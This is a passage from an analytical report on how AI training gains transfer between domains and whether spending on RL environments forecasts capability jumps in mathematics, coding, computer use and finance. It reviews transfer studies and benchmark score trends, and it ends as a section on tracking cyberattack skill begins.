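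In 2025, Toner asked how much improvement in automatically graded areas would spill over into other work. There were already some signs of spillover. Researchers had found that adding code to a model's pretraining data improved its logical reasoning outside code. Reasoning models had also learned to detect mistakes, backtrack and break problems into parts, which should help with almost any task.

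Evidence from products was harder to interpret. OpenAI's Deep Research tool got strong reviews for web research, but OpenAI had trained it with RL on browsing tasks. Toner couldn't tell whether its skill came from that training or from earlier training in mathematics and coding that let it learn browsing from little data.

Her best guess was that training gains would partly generalise, so developers would need only small, hand-made datasets of hundreds or thousands of examples for each new domain. She didn't know how broad a domain would be. One dataset might cover managing an online business, or developers might need separate ones for booking flights and scheduling meetings.

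### From one environment to 256

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on more kinds of problem improves its performance on kinds it was not trained on. They wrote 400 environments by hand. Each one generates unlimited puzzles of one type, such as sorting a list, and a program checks the answers. The puzzles start easy and get harder whenever the model solves at least 90% of those at the current top difficulty level.

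The researchers set aside 50 environments and took 50 problems from each to make a test of 2,500 problems. From the remaining environments they drew four training sets, each containing all the smaller ones. The smallest had only multiplication, the second added division, sorting and a game, and the other two had 16 and 256 environments. They trained four models on each set, one with seven billion weights and three with 1.5 billion, keeping all other settings identical.

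Each expansion of the set of training environments improved all four models on the 50 unfamiliar environments. The gains came from the greater variety of environments, not from more practice problems, since even the multiplication environment has an unlimited supply of problems.

However, some of the unfamiliar environments resembled ones in the training set. One involves finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and the training set of 256 includes close variants of that problem. Another is a version of the subset-sum puzzle, which is also in the training set. A larger training set is more likely to contain something similar to each test problem, so the models may have learned many specific skills as well as some general reasoning.

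Zeng and colleagues' other experiments show gains spreading further. They started with a 1.5-billion-weight model that had nearly stopped improving after its developers trained it for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems. Training it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing its original training for 3,600 GPU-hours instead raised the average by only 0.49 points.

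They also compared the 400 environments with about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems, starting from a model that hadn't yet had this kind of RL. After the same number of training steps, the model trained on the environments scored about two points higher on average. It did better on coding, logic and two of the mathematics tests, and about as well on AIME, a hard American competition exam. An outsider who knew that the developer had bought only puzzles would have had no reason to forecast better coding.

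### Training on one family of puzzles and testing on another

In *RLVE*, one test score covers many kinds of puzzle, so it can't show which kinds of practice help with which others. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, made that comparison directly. Their library has more than 100 puzzle generators grouped into families. They trained separate copies of a three-billion-weight model on single families, then tested each copy on families it hadn't practised. These are some of the results, as percentages of puzzles solved:

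| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| algorithms | algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| algorithms | geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| games | algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| logic | cognition | 11.6 | 24.9 |
| algebra | algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 |
| algebra | games | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| games | visual patterns written as text | 6.5 | 4.3 |

Training on algorithms raised algebra scores by 29 points, but training on algebra raised algorithms scores by only seven. Training on algebra or games also slightly lowered scores on the visual patterns.

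Oddly, the model trained on games improved little at the games themselves before levelling off, yet it gained 22 points in algebra. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that handling several constraints at once in a game is useful in algebra too. A more mundane explanation is that almost any RL teaches a small model to reason for longer and to write its answer where the grader can find it. Training included a small extra reward for correct formatting. The scores in the table exclude that reward, but a model that formats its answers properly will still lose fewer points on problems it solved correctly.

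*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains models to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, then tests them on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The score was 13% before training, 55% after the model had imitated worked examples and 65% after RL. The original model did badly largely because it ignored the required answer format, which it learned in the imitation stage. RL on counterexamples added at most about 10 points on general mathematics, although the first and last scores alone would suggest a 52-point transfer.

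Stojanovski and colleagues also trained two models, each with about three billion weights, on algebra, arithmetic and geometry puzzles, then tested them on established benchmarks. One gained 9.7 points on a test of competition mathematics and the other gained 1.1. On school word problems both gained 0.5 points, less than half the standard error. So transfer between domains may also depend a lot on the model.

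### Mathematics, code and conversation

Few studies compare training domains with the same budget. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Every training run used the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts, and the model made about 61,000 attempts per run. The runs mostly used a four-billion-weight model that had only been through pretraining. Some runs used competition mathematics, with a program checking the answers. Others used ordinary chat requests scored by a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer.

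| Test | Before training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Difficult open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics problems raised HumanEval coding scores by 24 points, even though the problems contained almost no programming. Conversation training raised them nearly as much. Formatting doesn't seem to explain the mathematics gains, since Yin and colleagues checked the errors on MATH-500 and found that the gains came mostly from fewer reasoning mistakes. They didn't report the same check for code.

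In conversation, by contrast, the mathematics-trained model improved a lot but finished far behind the conversation-trained one. Yin and colleagues also tested an existing model of the same size that had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields, and it scored about the same on open-ended requests as their mathematics-trained model. Buying more tasks with checkable answers would not have given a developer a better conversational assistant.

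An earlier study by Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained models with seven billion weights on mathematics, code or logic puzzles. The mathematics and code sets were limited to between 10,000 and 12,000 examples each, but the puzzle sets were smaller and the training schedules differed. Training on mathematics improved performance on puzzles, and training on puzzles improved performance on mathematics. Training on one kind of logic puzzle raised the MATH-500 score from 56.4% to 68.4%, compared with 76.0% after training on mathematics.

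Mathematics training appeared to damage coding, contrary to Yin and colleagues' result. The average score on two coding tests fell from 67.5% to 60.6% after training on varied mathematics problems, and to 29.6% after training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Li and colleagues think mathematics and coding need different kinds of reasoning.

This is doubtful, at least for the varied problems. That model's HumanEval score rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, while its score on MBPP, the other test of short programs, fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. A model is unlikely to get both much better and much worse at writing short programs. The MBPP prompts included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts had none, so the training may have disrupted how the model handled a particular prompt format. Li and colleagues blame formatting for the opposite case, in which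 code training lowered their base model's mathematics scores.

The Countdown result is more worrying. Both coding scores fell sharply, probably because the training was very narrow. When Li and colleagues added the varied mathematics problems to Countdown, the average coding score recovered to 64.2%, which fits the finding in *RLVE* that variety helps.

Transfer ratios calculated from the two studies range widely:

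| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Gain | Gain from direct training | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | conversation | MATH-500 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 0.93 |
| Yin and colleagues | conversation | AIME | 4.0 | 6.6 | 0.61 |
| Yin and colleagues | mathematics | Arena-Hard | 37.7 | 52.9 | 0.71 |
| Yin and colleagues | mathematics | AlpacaEval | 25.6 | 56.9 | 0.45 |
| Li and colleagues | logic puzzles | MATH-500 | 12.0 | 19.6 | 0.61 |
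| Li and colleagues | mathematics | logic puzzles | 15.0 | 52.9 | 0.28 |
| Li and colleagues | mathematics | code | −6.9 | 6.5 | −1.1 |

Most of the ratios are well above 0 and below 1. The ratio for a single pair of domains can vary a lot by test. For example, training on mathematics transfers to conversation at 0.45 on one test and 0.71 on another. The figures from Li and colleagues are rougher because the budgets weren't equal.

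Models trained with equal budgets may not learn equally. *GlyphBench* (2026), which trains models on games, also trains one comparison model on mathematics and another on code, using the same learning rate and number of attempts per update. The mathematics model improved quickly and then levelled off, while the code model learned more slowly and erratically. A transfer ratio measured early in training could therefore differ from one measured later.

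### From small models to frontier systems

These models are all small, with 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights. Zeng and colleagues ran each experiment on a single machine with eight GPUs for two to eight days. The tests are mostly short questions, many with checkable answers. None of these experiments trains a model on spreadsheets and then tests it on contract law, which would be closer to what developers now buy.

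Training gains may also transfer less in the best models. A model fresh from pretraining has many general habits to learn, such as checking its work and finishing with a clear answer, and it can probably pick these up from almost any domain. Yin and colleagues found that most of the gains in mathematics and coding arrived with the first 1,000 prompts, while the gains in conversation kept growing with more. Li and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Varied mathematics training raised the average puzzle score by 15 points in a purely pretrained model, but by only 6.5 in a version already trained to follow instructions.

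Developers of leading models made these general gains long ago, so a larger share of the remaining gains may be specific to each domain. *RLVE* shows that a model that has had a lot of RL can still make some general gains, but the 3.37 points it gained are few beside the 24-point jump on HumanEval. The two results come from different tests and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A large model already knows something about almost every field, so RL gains in one domain might spread to others if better general reasoning lets the model use that knowledge. A single number explains most of the variation in models' test scores, as broad transfer would predict, but scores would tend to rise together even if RL gains didn't spread at all, because developers train in many domains at once and better pretraining raises scores nearly everywhere.

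### What the environment industry says about transfer

Some people think the existence of an environment industry is evidence that training gains transfer poorly. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that much of the improvement people credit to better algorithms comes from better data. He notes that the open model Qwen3 has nearly the same design as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, and he attributes the difference almost entirely to training data aimed at the abilities people measure.

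Millidge compares today's AI industry to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software as rules. Developers now pay experts for worked examples and environments, then train models on them. Millidge argues that if a model needs this much tailored practice, it still lacks the core learning ability of a truly general AI. This made him expect such an AI slightly later than he had before. He says his argument rests more on experience than on detailed evidence, and he suggests testing it by training a 2022 model design and a 2025 design on both 2022 and 2025 data, with the same computing power, to see where the gains come from.

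The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of SemiAnalysis) builds on this in his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He thinks that if models will soon learn on the job, there is little point in training them to use Excel beforehand, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't close. He also considers the reply that developers need RL only to build an automated AI researcher, which would then solve the learning problem. He points out that a researcher doesn't need to make good PowerPoint slides, so developers that pay for practice with slides must expect their models to generalise poorly.

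Patel accepts that teaching a model common tools like browsers once is more efficient than doing so for every customer. But he thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. His example is a biologist who has to recognise a type of immune cell on slides that her laboratory prepares in its own way. Training a model separately for every such task would rarely be worthwhile.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the opposite explanation in a 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said RL environments aren't meant to teach every skill, and compared their use to the shift from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of text, mostly fiction as he remembers it, and the model generalised badly. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had specifically taught it. He expects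 the same from RL as it moves from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. He also said Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but conceded that models might not fully master the second kind.

Amodei is describing private results that would help his company if true. Still, developers would buy many kinds of environment under either his explanation or Patel's, so the purchases don't show which of them is right. Developers would also do this if training gains transferred only partly between domains. If coding practice gave a model 60% of the improvement in finance that direct practice would, a developer with paying customers in finance would still want the other 40%.

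Patel's PowerPoint argument has the same weakness. Training models to make slides is worthwhile if customers will pay for them, even if the developer expects its models to generalise well. The purchases do suggest that transfer is incomplete, because otherwise developers could train only on the cheapest tasks.

The shift away from mathematics is better evidence, since mathematics tasks are easy to produce. An environment founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other capabilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. The founder's remark doesn't necessarily contradict Yin and colleagues, because mathematics may help a small model write short programs without doing much for a leading model that has to run a customer database. The founder may also prefer to sell more expensive tasks, and developers may have moved on from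 mathematics simply because their models had become so good at it.

One AI researcher told Barber and Denain that a collection of tasks should build on common skills rather than be unrelated. That buyer seems to expect training gains to transfer between similar tasks, which fits the experiments better than expecting no transfer or transfer to every task.

Vendors' current products also partly support Toner's guess. A single contract can buy hundreds or thousands of tasks, about the dataset size she expected, and Surge's experiment with 1,000 rubric-graded prompts produced a large gain in a small model. But copies of individual applications, such as those Fleet sells, better fit her narrow version, in which each kind of work needs its own training. None of this shows that earlier training in mathematics and coding made the small datasets sufficient.

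Amodei's view would be much better supported if models improved as fast at work that developers have not targeted in training, perhaps railway dispatching, as they did at financial analysis.

### Adding spillovers to a spending map

With partial transfer, a tracker should add to each domain's own spending a share of the money spent on related domains:

signal for B = spending on B + sum over every other domain A of (spending on A × transfer ratio from A to B)

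In an invented example, a developer spends $60 million on coding, $30 million on finance, $10 million on law and nothing on data analysis. The transfer ratio from coding is 0.6 to data analysis, 0.3 to finance and 0.1 to law. The ratio from finance to law is 0.3, and all other ratios are zero.

| Domain | Own spending | Spillover | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | $60 million | 0 | $60 million |
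| Finance | $30 million | $18 million | $48 million |
| Data analysis | 0 | $36 million | $36 million |
| Law | $10 million | $15 million | $25 million |

Data analysis moves from last place to third without any direct funding. Someone tracking only direct spending would therefore see a jump there as coming without warning. The same could happen with cyberattack skill, which depends heavily on coding ability.

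The formula is crude because it assumes that gains add up, and the ratios are mostly unknown. Researchers could estimate them with little compute by using small open models. Each of Yin and colleagues' main runs took about three hours on one eight-GPU machine, so ten single-domain runs would take about 30 hours. Testing every trained model on all ten domains would give 90 transfer ratios. Long office tasks would take more compute to train on, and ratios from small models may be too high for leading ones. The small-model ratios should be more reliable for ranking how closely domains are related than for predicting the size of a gain.

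The *RLVE* results suggest recording the variety of a developer's environments as well as their cost. Spending on many kinds of task may raise general ability, even in domains where the developer buys no environments, while the same amount spent on one kind should have a narrower effect.

A tracker could compare forecasts based on direct spending, spending with spillovers, and total spending. If total spending predicted each domain's gains as well as the other two did, transfer would be so broad that breaking spending down by domain didn't improve the forecasts. If direct spending did best, the tracker could ignore spillovers. The spillover forecast has more numbers that can be adjusted to fit the results, so the tracker should set the spillover ratios before looking at them.

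## Spending and scores in four domains, 2024 to 2026

Mathematics, coding, computer use and office work (including finance) have the most evidence with known dates on both spending and ability. If scores in a domain rose after developers began buying tasks, the buying may have helped cause the rise. But outsiders get a warning only if they learn of the buying before scores rise, and they often learn of it months late.

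### Mathematics

OpenAI trained o1 partly on mathematics, and Kourabi and Patel write that large amounts of mathematics and code data also helped the OpenAI model that won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Demand for mathematics tasks then seemed to weaken, and in early 2026 one interviewee told Barber and Denain that "math might be shrinking".

Mathematics scores, by contrast, rose. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score was 48% in May 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% that September.

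The test changed between those last two scores. In June Epoch AI released a corrected set, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If, as an extreme case, 42% of the old Tier 4 problems were too flawed for any model to get credit, the best model in May would have solved 83% of the sound problems, and the best one at launch about 9%.

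| | Errors made no difference | 42% of old problems were unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5% | 9% |
| May 2026 | 48% | 83% |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Lead over the earlier trend | about 9 months | about 1.5 months |

The bottom row compares the four months after May with the ten months before, using Ho and colleagues' S-shaped ability scale. The true lead is probably in between, since many errors would have been harmless. The estimate is also imprecise, because at that end of the scale one more wrong answer would have reduced apparent progress by about two and a half months.

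AI capability in mathematics therefore probably did spike in 2026, by an uncertain amount, and someone tracking vendors' orders would have expected the opposite. This is evidence against the indicator, at least when it is measured by purchases from vendors.

There are reasonable explanations for the signal's failure. It was a hedged remark by one person. Mathematics tasks rarely need an environment, so developers can write or generate their own tasks instead of buying them. Demand can also fall because training has worked. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* points out that an environment loses value as models improve, because a developer can eventually have a strong model produce the training material.

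But if orders can fall both before and after a spike, a tracker can learn almost nothing from a fall in orders. It makes sense to ignore declines in spending, particularly in domains where tasks are cheap to make, and look only for unexpected increases.

### Coding

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports from real Python projects, which programmers checked for fairness before OpenAI released the set in August 2024. Anthropic reported scores on it with each major launch, which gives a fairly consistent series from one developer:

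| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% |

The best-known spending signal came in September 2025, when The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out the same month. By then the score had risen by 44 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 added only four more. Mechanize's launch in April 2025 was an earlier hint, but the score had already nearly doubled by then.

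Spending could still have caused the gains. Developers were training on coding problems in 2024, and they could build tasks from public code without hiring anyone. Outsiders didn't hear about the spending in time for it to be a warning.

Flawed tests partly explain why scores rose slowly at the end. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Those problems make up about 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every fair problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so Claude Opus 4.5 was already close to the limit.

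The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

Developers had also changed what they were buying by then. A founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments were moving from bug fixes in the style of SWE-bench Verified to copies of an engineer's whole working setup, with GitHub, an issue tracker and a code editor. Improvement at that kind of work would barely have raised SWE-bench Verified scores.

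Early 2026 offers better evidence for the indicator. A few months after the billion-dollar report, models did much better than Greenblatt had expected on large, easily checked software tasks. The report came first, with a useful lead time. But coding had already been improving quickly for more than a year, and Greenblatt didn't mainly credit better environments, so it's hard to say that the spending news would have improved anyone's forecast.

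### Computer use

Computer use means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The standard test has been OSWorld, in which a model works on a real desktop and a program checks the final state of the files and applications. In October 2024 Anthropic reported a score of 14.9% for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from screenshots alone. OpenAI reported 38.1% for its Computer-Using Agent in January 2025. Later that year, Anthropic reported 42.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 in May and 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

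The best score rose by about one point a month in early 2025 and nearly five a month over the summer, so that summer is the best candidate for a spike in computer-use ability. Some of the rise may have come from fixes to the test, since the later scores use a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified.

The obvious spending signal is OpenAI's purchase of hundreds of website copies for ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI launched that product in July 2025, so it probably bought at least some of the copies before the summer's gains. However, Kourabi and Patel give no purchase dates, and they published their account in January 2026, more than three months after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also report that developers reuse logs from earlier practice runs in later stages of training, so one batch of websites could contribute to several releases. This makes a single lead time hard to define.

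It's also unclear why OpenAI's purchases would help Anthropic's model. Computer use was already a priority for Anthropic, so it had its own reasons to invest. The two companies may simply have decided to invest in it at about the same time.

*UI-Mate* has cleaner evidence that practice in environments improves computer use. A team at Tencent started with an open model with 27 billion weights and built a pipeline that generates tasks, sets up the software and checks the results. They first trained the model to imitate successful attempts, then trained it with RL. On the team's own test of 100 long office tasks across 41 applications, the model fully completed 41.0%, up from 23.3% before training. It also scored 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score a year earlier.

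The comparison doesn't separate the effects of imitation and RL, and the team wrote the office test itself. But the result is a problem for anyone tracking vendors, because a pipeline like this needs few outside orders. In another experiment, the team showed the model one recorded demonstration of each task, with no extra training, and full completion on a set of 33 office tasks rose from 17.2% to 35.4%. Better instructions can produce as large a jump as the training did.

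The best reported rate of full completion on OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, was 20.6% in June 2026. Later results give partial credit, so they aren't comparable with that figure. The Tencent model fully completed 41.0% of the office tasks, but its average progress through them was 76.9%. Comparing one developer's full completions with another's partial credit could therefore show a 36-point jump even if the two models were identical.

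### Office and finance work

In early 2026, a founder predicted to Barber and Denain that "enterprise workflows are going to explode this year", because developers care most about work that is valuable and quantifiable. The founder meant office work done in business software, such as updating customer records or filing an expense report.

This forecast about orders seems to have been right. Fleet's reported revenue grew very quickly between late 2025 and mid-2026. Investors followed more slowly, and Stanciuc did not report Plato's funding round for simulated offices until 28 October 2026.

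Whether ability also jumped depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a tax return or a slide deck. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties.

Claude Opus 4.1 led OpenAI's original results with 47.6%. Kourabi and Patel put GPT-5.2, released that December, at around 71%. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

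Most of the rise therefore came before or just as the founder was predicting a boom in orders. On the S-shaped scale, progress was slower from December to March than in the autumn, so there is no sign of a spike after the forecast. Kourabi and Patel think that purchased environments had already helped two Chinese models of late 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, and that better slides and spreadsheets come directly from additional RL. If they're right, the important spending happened in 2025, and the forecast described a trend already well under way.

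The GDPval record then becomes hard to use. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). In November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) and switched to an internal test called GDPval v2, which uses longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but this gain can't be added to the earlier series, which stopped at 83% on different tasks.

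Within office work, finance has an outside test with several scores from 2026. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, runs a benchmark called Finance Agent on the work of financial analysts. The questions in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* cover research in the filings that public companies make to the US securities regulator, and experts from banks and hedge funds helped to write them. These are the best scores on the two later versions:

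| Version | As of | Best score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 30 August 2026 | 60.60% | AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026) |
| v2 | 29 October 2026 | 65.40% | Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* |
| v2.1 | 19 November 2026 | 69.47% | Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* |

Some of the apparent nine-point gain in under three months comes from the new version. Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.40% on v2 and 67.66% on v2.1. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 4.3 points higher on v2.1 than on v2, and Muse Spark Open scored 0.7 points lower. Counting only gains within a version leaves about 6.6 points. Without comparable scores from before August, nobody can tell whether that is faster than the earlier trend.

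Comparing developers at one moment is more informative. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more on data than its rivals, yet in November its GPT-6 Astra ranked 31st on Finance Agent, scoring 60.43% at $7.82 per test. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 67.54% at $0.18 per test. Total data spending was a poor guide to performance on this benchmark, though OpenAI may have spent little on data for finance research.

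The GPT-6.2 models make the picture stranger. OpenAI's own test shows clear gains in professional work, and Vals AI's shows almost none:

| Upgrade | GDPval v2 | Finance Agent v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | +6.2 points | +0.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol | +5.3 points | −2.9 points |

The more likely explanation is that the two tests measure different work, though OpenAI may have chosen a test that suits its models. GDPval v2 grades whole projects, and IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI trained the new Astra to follow professionals' own templates for slides, spreadsheets and documents. That training wouldn't help much with finding a figure in a company filing. Anyone who compares "finance spending" with scores on a single finance test could easily miss improvement in other finance work.

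Nine developers hold the top 20 places on Finance Agent v2.1, and only 6.5 points separate first place from twentieth. One possible reason is that they buy the same products. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese developers have bought products that Anthropic and OpenAI already use, because they know those are good.

Another possible reason is distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. It costs much less than RL and requires no environment. ChinaTalk's evidence on which of the two matters more is mixed. Mistral Large 4 seems to have gained mainly from RL, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 gained more from imitation. MiMo-V2.6 Pro scored 64.26% on Finance Agent, so a good finance score may not mean that a developer spent much on finance environments.

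The same models score far lower on harder tests. BankerToolBench, from McGill University and the training-data seller Handshake AI, has 100 tasks that take a human banker five hours on average. In one, the model builds a valuation in Excel from a folder of company documents, and the rubric gives credit for a working switch between scenarios and for revenue figures that link to their source sheet. Rubrics average about 150 criteria.

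GPT-5.4, the best of nine models, produced an acceptable starting point on only 16% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. The bankers judged none of the models' work ready to send to a client. The same model matched or beat professionals in 83% of GDPval comparisons.

Samaya AI (2026), which sells AI tools to investors, reported in July that the best general-purpose model scored 49.2% on its FrontierFinance test. In November the best model scored 12% on the test in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which covers finance, law, software engineering and eight other fields. Neither result can be compared with an earlier score, but both are useful baselines for tracking future scores.

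Older finance tests disappear just as quickly. Vals AI stopped running its test on long credit agreements because scores had saturated, although the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored only 73.19% in August, according to Vals AI's *CorpFin*. Finance has had several tests in 2026, but none has lasted long enough to establish a trend and then show a departure from it.

### The loop from benchmark to environment

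Spending often responds to a published benchmark. Models do badly on it, vendors build practice tasks that target the failures, and scores rise. This happened early in coding, where many environments have the same structure as SWE-bench.

In August 2026 the company Halluminate published the Westworld Finance Diligence Bench, which tests how well AI models carry out the checks a buyer makes before acquiring a company. *RL Environments for Financial Services* describes the benchmark's 88 problems, which use anonymised data from real private deals. The models work on simulated desktops, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Working deal professionals wrote and reviewed every problem, and AI judges and fixed checks score the results.

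The best of seven leading models averaged 51% on the test. In one task that Shao describes, the model had to mark up changes to a contract document using 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings. The deal terms changed along the way, so the model had to find the latest instructions and leave the agreed provisions alone. Models often left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis or relied on outdated information.

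The company turns failures like these into new environments. The chief executive estimates that the complexity of environments doubles every six to eight months. If an environment stays useful for about that long, models released by about spring 2027 should show gains from practice on the August failures. A vendor's benchmark may therefore be a better public signal than a funding round, because it identifies the skill and comes out before the training.

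There are two problems with relying on the 51% score. Halluminate was already selling finance environments before August, so the score doesn't show how models perform without this kind of practice. The company also benefits from publishing a test that leading models fail, because the result advertises its products.

A rise on Westworld, Halluminate's own benchmark, would also be weak evidence of a jump in AI capability in finance, because Halluminate's customers will have trained their models on tasks that its staff designed with the same failures in mind. A finance test from a different source, such as BankerToolBench, is a better check. If Westworld scores rise by 30 points and BankerToolBench scores barely move, the spending has mostly made models better at Halluminate's kind of problem. If both rise well above their earlier trends, AI capability in finance has probably jumped.

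Other companies are also combining tests and training. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, designed its test of legal checks before acquisitions both to evaluate models and to help train them. Turing, which sells environments, has written more than 500 tasks about an invented company, Cirrus Sleep, whose financial records contain deliberate mismatches. It tested six models on 40 of the tasks, and the rest would be an obvious choice for training.

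Developers also run this loop privately. Tencent's *UI-Mate* team broke its model's failed attempts into smaller tasks and used them for further training. It also tracked which skills its tasks covered, because task generators tend to produce short jobs in a single application, which are the easiest to make. In such cases, outsiders see the better model at the end but no benchmark or purchase order.

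### When ability comes before spending

In the loop, poor scores lead to spending, but good scores can too, which is a more serious problem for the indicator. Developers prefer tasks that their model already passes occasionally, so they are most likely to start buying environments in a domain when ability there has just begun to appear.

Suppose a model passes 3% of the tasks in some domain when a developer starts buying environments. Suppose also that the purchases make no difference, and that ability in the domain grows steadily at the same rate as in the earlier example of an S-shaped curve. The pass rate will still be about 19% after one year and 63% after two. A tracker would record a purchase followed by a large rise and count it as a success, even though the purchases had no effect.

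Past success also attracts money. Barber and Denain say that coding remains a major source of demand partly because training on code has already produced gains. Commercial demand also attracts investment. If banks start paying for models because they've become somewhat useful, developers will have both the revenue and the motive to buy finance environments, but the models might have kept improving without them.

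Test-makers, like investors, favor fields where they expect AI to make money. Kan and colleagues chose the fields in *GDPx* by where they expect AI to earn the most, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. A sudden improvement in insurance work could go unnoticed because nobody was investing in it or testing it. Missing such improvements would make spending look like a better predictor of capability jumps than it is.

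Researchers can partly correct for these effects by comparing domains that start with similar scores but differ in how much developers spend on them. They can also compare successive releases from one model family. ChinaTalk argues that models in the same generation, such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, share one pretraining run, so any gains between them come from later training. If so, the domains that improved most between two such releases should be the ones where the developer had recently added practice. This comparison would rule out pretraining as an explanation, but not distillation or better surrounding software.

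Exclusive contracts might allow the clearest comparison. If only one developer bought a set of finance tasks, its model should pull ahead of rivals that had been level with it. But developers have the most reason not to disclose these contracts.

### The four records side by side

The lead times below run from the date the spending became public to the date of the score that completed the rise. A negative lead time means the spending became public after that score. The purchase dates are missing in every domain.

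| Domain | Public spending signal | Score rise | Lead time | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | demand "might be shrinking", early 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4: 48% to 97.6%, May to September 2026 | none, since the signal pointed the wrong way | corrected problems, tasks made in-house |
| Coding | Anthropic's reported $1 billion discussions, September 2025 | SWE-bench Verified: 33% to 77%, June 2024 to September 2025 | about 0 months | problems seen in training, better software around the model |
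| Computer use | OpenAI's website copies, reported January 2026 | OSWorld: 42% to 61%, May to September 2025 | about −3 months | gains carried over from coding |
| Office and finance work | forecast that enterprise workflows would "explode", early 2026; for finance, Halluminate's benchmark, August 2026 | GDPval: 48% to 71%, September to December 2025; Finance Agent v2: 60.6% to 65.4%, August to October 2026 | about −1 month for GDPval, unknown for finance | general improvement, earlier unreported purchases, distillation |

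## Cyberattack and biology skills as tests of the indicator

Safety evaluators worry less about AI getting better at spreadsheets than about whether models can break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. A few months' notice of either of these dangerous skills could matter a great deal. Cyberattack skill has a good record of measurements, and developers have commented publicly on where it came from. Biology has far fewer measurements, because experiments are slow and expensive.

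### The jump in cyberattack skill

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their cyber abilities since 2023. Its main measure, which resembles METR's time horizon, is the length of security task that a model completes 80% of the time. Length here means how long the task would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. Every model gets 2.5 million tokens per task, which makes results comparable but understates what the best models can do.

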